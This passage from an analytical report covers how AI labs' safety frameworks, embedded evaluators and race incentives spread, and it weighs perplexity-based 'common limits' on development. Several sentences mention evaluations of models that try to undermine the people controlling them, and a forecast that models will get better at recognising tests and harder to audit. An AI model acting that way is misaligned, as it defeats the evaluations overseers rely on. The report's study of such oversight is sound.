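Competition also limits what the public can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

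METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about AI systems building their own successors, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. If those calls succeed, Anthropic's openness will have influenced its rivals through lawmakers, without any rival choosing to imitate it.

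### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are a better test because their history is well documented:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| By May 2024 | Google DeepMind has published a framework |
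| May 2024 | Twenty companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| By November 2025 | Twelve of the twenty have done so |
| By February 2026 | California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks |

In a 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would "serve as a prototype for other companies". It also hoped the policy might inform governments. Anthropic now says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. Williams and Freund give this claim some outside support, writing that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

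The dates alone are less convincing, because OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic and may already have been working on it. The British government was also drawing attention to the subject. Wang and colleagues cite, for example, an overview of safety policies that Meta prepared for the November summit. Imitation, government attention and independent work could all have contributed to OpenAI's decision.

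Governments seem to have mattered more for the labs that followed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published theirs only after the summit produced a promise to do so. But that promise drew on the three existing frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, so governments were asking other companies to do what the early labs had already done voluntarily.

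This is a real influence, and Anthropic had planned for it, but it relies on more than the market-like forces that Amodei emphasises. It may also last longer, because a company short of money can ignore a rival's good example but still has a legal duty to publish a framework.

Most companies adopted the same type of document, a safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that these frameworks describe similar methods, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and having people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They differ in where they set the thresholds for action, how often they require tests, and how far the company promises to go in response.

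The Seoul signatories had also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their chosen limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong commitment to putting emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. Yet companies were least willing to be precise about this promise, which would cost them the most to keep. Almost none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored specified when the company would pause.

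Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason safety practices fail to spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies may score badly on risk governance because they have not adopted existing methods. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, while Microsoft scored 25% and Amazon 21%, even though both have long experience of running large organisations. Companies with less capable models may face less pressure to explain their precautions. These scores measure only what a framework contains, but they are evidence against the idea that companies will adopt a good practice once someone has shown it is possible.

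### Embedded evaluators

The practice of embedding evaluators seemed to spread much faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too. Less than a week later, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories, linked to posts on the subject by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

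Publicity is a simpler explanation for Altman's response than hiring. He responded within a day, too soon for candidates to have turned OpenAI down over embedded evaluators, though he may have expected to lose staff later. NPR reports that his promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had announced its own programme. He also promised "employee-like access", a phrase Amodei uses too, which suggests that Anthropic influenced the form of the promise.

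The idea of outside checks predates Anthropic's announcement. METR had run its pilot with four labs months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN reporting that those talks grew out of an essay Hassabis published in July. He had proposed a body like the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

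The US government then made its own request through a voluntary White House accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord included internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined it later in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced in October that METR staff had started work, cited both the accord and the company's earlier promise.

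Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It had also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. If Anthropic spends that money, the practice will cost it an average of at least $200 million a year, as much as the whole Pentagon contract it lost.

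OpenAI's embedded assessment programme began on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models.

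These teams have much less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

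Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September statement. The accord is easier to satisfy because companies need only work with outside auditors or evaluators, without giving them access like an employee's. A government request can bring in more companies but also give an early adopter an excuse to do less than it first promised.

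Whether embedded evaluation has really spread depends on how labs carry it out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by GovAI in September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Pilots of six weeks or four months are only a start toward that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

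Evaluators may also not be independent of the labs. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked labs not to use evaluators with which they have other significant commercial business. Accenture helps companies deploy AI, so whether it meets that condition depends on how much of this work involves Anthropic. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. But he also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which, if true, suggests that Goodfire isn't interested only in OpenAI's money.

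The other signatories of the accord have yet to show what they will do. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December all six agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's Nadella had joined the public call for evaluators.

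### What stayed behind and what got weaker

Many companies have resisted even the less expensive practices. By November 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, and five companies from other countries. Chinese developers probably face less pressure from job candidates and American politicians, and if a practice spreads only among American labs, their foreign competitors can continue without it.

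Expensive safety practices have spread even less. Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI's August pause, and most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had disclosed nothing about how they protect model weights.

Williams and Freund want other companies to copy Anthropic's promise to match a rival's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same, because this would let good practices spread from any lab, not just the leading one. The cost condition makes the promise easier to keep, but it excludes safeguards that are better because a company spent more on them.

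Weaker practices can spread too. Six months after Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are less careful, OpenAI added one to its own framework. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, since it faced the same competition. But if the release of OpenAI's first framework three months after Anthropic's suggests that Anthropic was a good influence, the timing of the exception suggests that its influence may have been bad in this case.

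In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and introduced risk reports and public goals. Williams and Freund both feared that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports and goals. Companies are most easily persuaded to follow an example when it saves them money, so a respected lab may find imitators more easily when it relaxes a rule than when it tightens one.

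Mowshowitz objects on a more basic level that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every lab could copy the most careful one and the industry would still be unsafe. Amodei believes an example has more influence when the leading company sets it. On this view, a lab that wants to improve the others has a reason to stay ahead of them, though Amodei admits that doing so speeds up the field.

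## When a lab's belief in its own responsibility speeds the race

Amodei wants Anthropic near the front of the field partly because he thinks other companies will then take more notice of its example. A lab may also want to lead for the simpler reason that its people think a rival would build the technology more dangerously. Their concern for humanity then gives them a reason to go faster, and staying ahead can look like a duty.

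### Two labs that each think they are the careful one

In the simple two-lab race, once the rival is building, concern for the public no longer affects whether a lab builds too, because the danger is the same whoever wins. If the lab thinks the rival's system would be worse than its own, that concern becomes a reason to build.

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A lab wants only to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. It estimates the risk at 10% from its own system and 20% from its rival's. If only the rival builds, the lab expects a 20% risk. If both build, each has an even chance of winning and only the winner's system poses a risk, so the lab expects a 15% risk plus whatever the race adds by leaving less time for tests. Joining the race therefore lowers the risk the lab expects as long as the race adds less than 5 percentage points.

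Now suppose the rival thinks the same way about the first lab, while both systems would really carry a 15% risk. The race adds 4 points:

| | One lab builds | Both labs build |
|---|---|---|
| Risk as each lab sees it when deciding whether to join | 20% | 19% |
| True risk | 15% | 19% |

Both labs join the race, each believing that it has made the world slightly safer, but the true risk rises by 4 points. Neither lab acted selfishly, but at least one of them is wrong, because each thinks the other is twice as dangerous as itself.

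More generally, joining looks worthwhile to a lab when the risk added by the race is smaller than the lab's chance of winning multiplied by the gap between its rival's risk and its own. If the lab lowered its estimate of the rival's risk from 20% to 17%, the gap would shrink to 7 points and the lab would stay out of a race that added 4. If its original estimates were correct, joining would reduce the risk by a point. So the reasoning can be sound, but it depends heavily on how accurately a lab can judge a competitor.

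A lab's reason to take part in the race becomes a reason to lead it because leading improves the lab's chance of winning. By the lab's own estimates, raising its odds from 50% to 60% cuts the risk by 1 point, so it would speed up to get those odds even if doing so added 0.8 points. If the rival speeds up equally, the odds return to even and the race is 1.6 points more dangerous than before.

Both labs would still prefer that nobody built anything, since the risk would then be zero. With the original numbers, a lab should build only if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is below about 9%. Building therefore makes sense only if the lab believes that its rival would build a more dangerous system and would almost certainly do so whatever anyone else did.

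### "Someone other than Google"

Altman expressed something close to both beliefs in a May 2015 email to Musk, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

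OpenAI's founders made the same case more politely in public. They wrote in their announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, that the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". By their reasoning, an institution that followed the leaders would not have been enough.

The emails also show the belief affecting decisions. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, which Google owned, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 a year. Musk told the new staff they were outgunned but had right on their side. Two months later, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to act urgently and pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

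Musk was a competitive businessman long before he worried about DeepMind, so he might have pushed just as hard to win in another industry. The moral case was also useful for recruiting. While editing the announcement, he reminded Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. Still, these were private messages between people who already agreed, so they are better evidence of what the founders believed than a mission statement would be.

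By 2017, OpenAI found it hard to separate being careful from being first. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, listed what the company needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI". The list began with having the best AI results each year. It also included raising the number of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and said a for-profit company should follow the nonprofit from 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit. Even so, the reasoning is clear enough. Safety seemed to require leading the field, which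 required expensive hardware and therefore investors.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after it refused to give him control of the planned company, saying this would go against its mission. Five years later, he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a version that served human interests.

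### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a similar complaint, that it took safety too lightly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amodei later told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*.

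Amodei gives a fuller account in his November essay. He had come to believe that the danger from AI depended on the choices of the people building it and the societies governing it, rather than being fixed, and that a careful company could therefore reduce the risk from its own models and, by example, from everyone else's. He insists that this is different from hurrying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

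Anthropic's early behaviour supports him. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company's seven founders kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which started one anyway. The founders' decision is good evidence that concern for others can slow a lab down, and Singh writes that they have told investors they are prepared to hold back again. But anyone at Anthropic who wanted to argue against holding back now had a memorable example of a rival releasing first.

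At least two of today's leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, began partly because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. Each new lab gave the existing ones another competitor. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without the split, because Google and Meta also had ample money and commercial reasons to build it.

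### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, updated on 1 December, that Anthropic's good intentions have become a reason to race. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

He starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify when they protect its position. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind.

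Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company was unsure whether to do any research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, as desirable. He also cites two policies that Anthropic dropped because of competition. It removed its promise to pause in February, and it reversed a decision to stop offering some customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their data. That reversal may have pleased those customers, but it presumably makes misuse harder to detect.

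Anthropic could have changed its strategy for other reasons. Its leaders may have learned that a lab needs powerful models to do useful safety research, or they may have wanted the revenue. The "high bar" is one employee's impression, and outsiders can't measure it. But it fits the public record fairly well, since none of Anthropic's known sacrifices for safety has made it lose its place among the leading labs.

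Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly said in September that the companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to PBS.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world", and he does not accuse his former colleagues of hypocrisy. He credits the company with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, doing valuable alignment research, working on regulation and putting great effort into raising awareness of AI's risks. He also counts the embedded evaluators, the pretraining delay and the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices. This makes his argument more troubling, because replacing Anthropic's leaders with kinder ones would not solve the problem he describes.

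He weighs these achievements against the speed Anthropic has added to the race. He thinks Anthropic has pushed the frontier forward, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers. He does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so his conclusion that the harm may outweigh the good remains a judgement.

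### Why thinking better of a rival is uncomfortable

Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. In the most original part of the letter, Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make its own speed harder to defend. In the two-lab example, the race adds 4 points of risk, so a lab with even odds of winning has a safety reason to take part only if it believes its rival is at least 8 points more dangerous than itself.

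Zarkesh's main test case is OpenAI's decision in November to publish figures showing how well its models predict text. Labs normally keep these figures secret because they show how quickly a lab's training is improving. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch". Amodei gave it one sentence in his essay, and Zarkesh found that dismissive, according to IT之家.

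One sentence is weak evidence of bias. Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit from limits based on these figures, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Amodei might have had the same doubts. Zarkesh also accepts that there are historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, which has, among other things, dropped its promise to stop competing with a careful rival. But he argues that almost any proposal will face reasonable objections, and that Anthropic may struggle to tell which of its own objections come from a wish to stay ahead. Faisal (2026) notes in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

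Motivated reasoning is the habit of accepting arguments more readily when they lead to a conclusion one wants. Both money and a person's moral self-image can produce it. Zarkesh writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He found it deeply unsettling himself and did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Bengio made a similar admission about the years when he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote.

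Group identity can make the problem worse. Biologists call it "competitive altruism" when individuals compete to be generous because others prefer generous partners. A lab that competes for idealistic recruits is in a somewhat similar position, and the competition may improve its behaviour, as Amodei hopes. But the lab that wins also gathers people who already believe it is the responsible one. Zarkesh says he used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" and did not realise at the time that its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies.

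Anthropic's staff can't all be suppressing their doubts, because Hubinger and Marks publicly supported parts of Coxon's criticism while working there. People who quit an excellent job also have a self-image to protect, which gives them a reason to conclude that leaving was right. Zarkesh says his conversations since quitting have strengthened his conviction. He and Bengio describe their own thinking, so their testimony can't show how common such reasoning is inside labs or how many decisions it has changed.

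### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders can accept most of this and still think the company should keep building frontier models. If it stopped, many of its researchers and customers, and much of its computing power, would probably go to companies that worry less about safety. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A lab that slightly overestimates its own virtue may still be right that quitting would make things worse.

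Unlike an outside critic, a leading lab can also try safeguards on the most capable models, show that they work and tell lawmakers what they cost. It can offer cautious people work that affects those models directly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had led research into the potential dangers of AI, to help design Claude's character. He could hardly have done the same work at an organisation with no widely used model.

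Such influence can change the result of the two-lab example, which assumed that neither lab affects the other's safety. Suppose each system would have a true risk of 15%, but competition leads each lab to copy the other's best precautions, lowering both risks to 10%. The race adds 4 points, bringing the total to 14%, slightly less than the 15% risk if one lab had built alone. In that case, the labs' mistaken beliefs about each other would do no harm. For the strategy to work, a lab's good influence has to reduce the risk by more than its speed increases it.

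Amodei calls this difficulty "a real tension". He says that Anthropic has tried to manage it for six years and has surely made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz replies that by racing towards superintelligence in order to improve the industry's standards, Anthropic induces other labs to race as well as to improve their standards. He thinks this is a poor trade if even the best standards are inadequate. He also points out that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker there. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than whether Anthropic should lead or quit, because it could also stay close enough to the lead to influence other labs but decline to go first, as it once planned to do.

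The underlying disagreement is about where the danger comes from. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe that excellent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If so, a careful lab may be far safer than a careless one. If the problem is much harder than that, both could fail. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". For example, if the risk is 45% when the careful lab wins and 50% when the careless one does, and each is equally likely to win, the careful lab's entry lowers the average risk by 2.5 points. It should then join only if the race adds less than that, even though it is right about being safer.

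### What would settle the disagreement

The spread of safety frameworks offers some evidence about whether a lab in second place can influence its rivals. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, OpenAI had the stronger model and far more users. If Anthropic's example influenced the framework that OpenAI published soon afterwards, Anthropic did not need to be ahead to have that influence. This supports Mowshowitz's view only modestly, because governments may also have prompted OpenAI.

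Anthropic's pretraining delay could show how much its speed affects its rivals. Evaluators could compare rivals' planned dates for starting training runs and releasing models with the actual dates. If rivals relaxed their schedules after Anthropic announced the delay, its earlier speed was probably putting pressure on them. If they carried on as before, leaving the frontier might do little to slow the race, which would help Anthropic's defence. But six weeks is a short test, and companies change their plans for many reasons. Internal documents explaining why a lab brought a launch forward would be more informative than the dates.

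A lab's case for staying ahead depends on its belief that it is safer than its rivals. One group of evaluators could test this belief by examining several labs with equal access and the same methods, then estimating how much riskier one lab's models would be than another's at the same level of capability. If they found Anthropic only slightly safer than OpenAI, Anthropic would have much less reason to stay ahead. A large and lasting safety advantage would strengthen its case, unless Anthropic's lead was itself making OpenAI less careful.

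Researchers could look for motivated reasoning more directly by asking staff at each lab to estimate the danger from their own company's models and from its rivals'. If the staff of every lab rated their own models the safest, most of them would have to be wrong. Researchers could also show staff descriptions of real safety measures, naming the company to some readers but not to others. Anthropic's staff might reasonably rate a measure lower when told it came from OpenAI, since a company's record is evidence of whether it will follow through. But if they lowered their rating much more than independent experts who knew the same record did, loyalty or self-interest would be a likely cause.

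A lab could also commit itself before it sees the evidence. Anthropic could publish what OpenAI would have to do to count as careful enough, and how much of its lead Anthropic would give up in return. If OpenAI then met those conditions and Anthropic responded by adding new ones, Zarkesh's account would become much harder to dismiss.

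## Whether shared concern can coordinate many labs

If two labs each have a 90% chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that both hold back is 81%. The chance that all hold back falls to 59% with five labs and 35% with ten. For ten labs to have a 90% chance of all holding back, each would need to be about 99% likely to do so. Conscientious labs can therefore fail to coordinate just because there are many of them.

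Real labs watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A lab may refuse to hold back because it wants to win whatever the others do, or only because it doubts that they will hold back. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of refusing, and doubt accounts for eight of those ten percentage points. If every lab knew that the others were willing to hold back, and knew that the others knew this too, the doubt would disappear and each lab would hold back 98% of the time. Five labs would then all hold back about 90% of the time, and ten labs 82%.

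A conditional promise can also remove doubt. Suppose each of ten labs promises to stop at a limit only if the other nine do. Each lab risks little by promising, because any refusal releases it, but one unwilling lab also releases all the others. The labs could instead agree that the willing ones will stop once there are at least eight of them. If each lab is independently willing with a probability of 90%, at least eight will be willing 93% of the time. This agreement would take effect much more often, but it might leave two labs racing.

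How much damage the two abstaining labs could do depends on how advanced they are. In Polborn's race model, the least restricted system determines the danger for everyone, so a single abstainer at the frontier could cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. If the abstainers are a year behind, the other labs have some time before that happens.

### From evaluators to common limits

In July 2026, lab employees asked for tools to pace AI development, and that autumn their employers began proposing possible tools.

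Amodei set out three steps on 12 September, each needing more participants than the last. In the first, a single company could accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

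Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study these problems in real systems. He believed that an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

Google, Meta and xAI were among the companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September. The companies accepted its controls and audits and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

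The accord is useful evidence of what Google, Meta and xAI will accept in public, but it covers how each company supervises its models, not how fast the models improve. President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives who sign the same document can still have very different ideas of what they have agreed to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

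Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could change as safety techniques improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier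 lab should be willing to make", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

A few hours earlier, Amodei had published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit.

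| Proposal | What labs would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps, 12 September | The rate of unchecked progress, with no figure | Companies and governments, with evaluators checking |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing directly related to speed | Each company's board and auditors |
| Pachocki's common limits, 22 November | Perplexity and other measurements, with no figure | Not specified |
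| Altman and Brockman's essay, 30 November | How far AI exceeds human abilities | Not specified |
| Amodei's five principles, 30 November | Among other things, how soon a new model may help build its successors | Federal law |

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, noticed that in the two essays of 30 November, Amodei worried mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worried about how much smarter than people it should become. A lab could address one concern without the other, either by racing to a fixed limit on capability and stopping there, or by improving its models slowly without ever accepting a limit.

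The essays also differ on the role of government. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that OpenAI gave fewer details than Anthropic and did not mention government involvement. Altman and Brockman said that shared standards should keep more cautious companies from falling behind, but without an enforcer, that protection depends on every competitor keeping its word.

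### What perplexity measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen.

For example, suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token passage a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

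Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. For a passage of n tokens, it is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here, each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The two models in the example score about 1.39 and 0.69, and lower is better.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models score about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit.

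He estimated when new dangers would appear, but he did not say that labs should stop at that point. As Stanciuc notes, he did not name a first limit or say when it should take effect.

Labs may not have long to choose one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the newer one.

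The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration might be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports both points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts that measurement explains the acceleration, even in part. Still, if labs need two years to agree on a limit, the models it was meant to restrain may already exist by then.

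### Why labs that fear the same danger disagree about the limit

Labs would first have to make their scores comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 104 on the logarithmic scale. One lab divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its model scores 104/130, or 0.80. The other divides it into 160 smaller tokens, so its model scores 104/160, or 0.65. A rule that labs must stop when their score falls below 0.70 would stop the second lab but not the first, although neither model is better.

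Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that common limits would put Anthropic at a disadvantage because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

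They seem to be right about the adjustment. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes a correction that multiplies each model's score by its token count to recover the total surprise, then divides by the same number for every model. In the example, both labs would score 0.80. But Davidmanheim's complaint was also about trust. He thought a lab making a good-faith offer should not leave its competitor to explain why the rule needs correcting to be fair.

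The choice of text matters too. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, and a model that predicts code well may be worse at predicting law or conversation. For this reason, Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build a benchmark that covers 546 kinds of English text and code. In Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan says that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared, because each lab used its own data and units.

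A shared test set would solve this, but perplexity would still be an imperfect guide to ability because it rewards a model for being confident as well as for being right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the examples he chose from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with o3's 149. GPT-4.5 would therefore have reached a limit based on loss before the more capable o3 did.

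Evidence from the past few years supports him. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs turned to reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining scores set just above GPT-4's could have allowed most of that progress.

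Such a limit might even make AI more dangerous. If labs could not improve pretraining, they would have more reason to use their computing power for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

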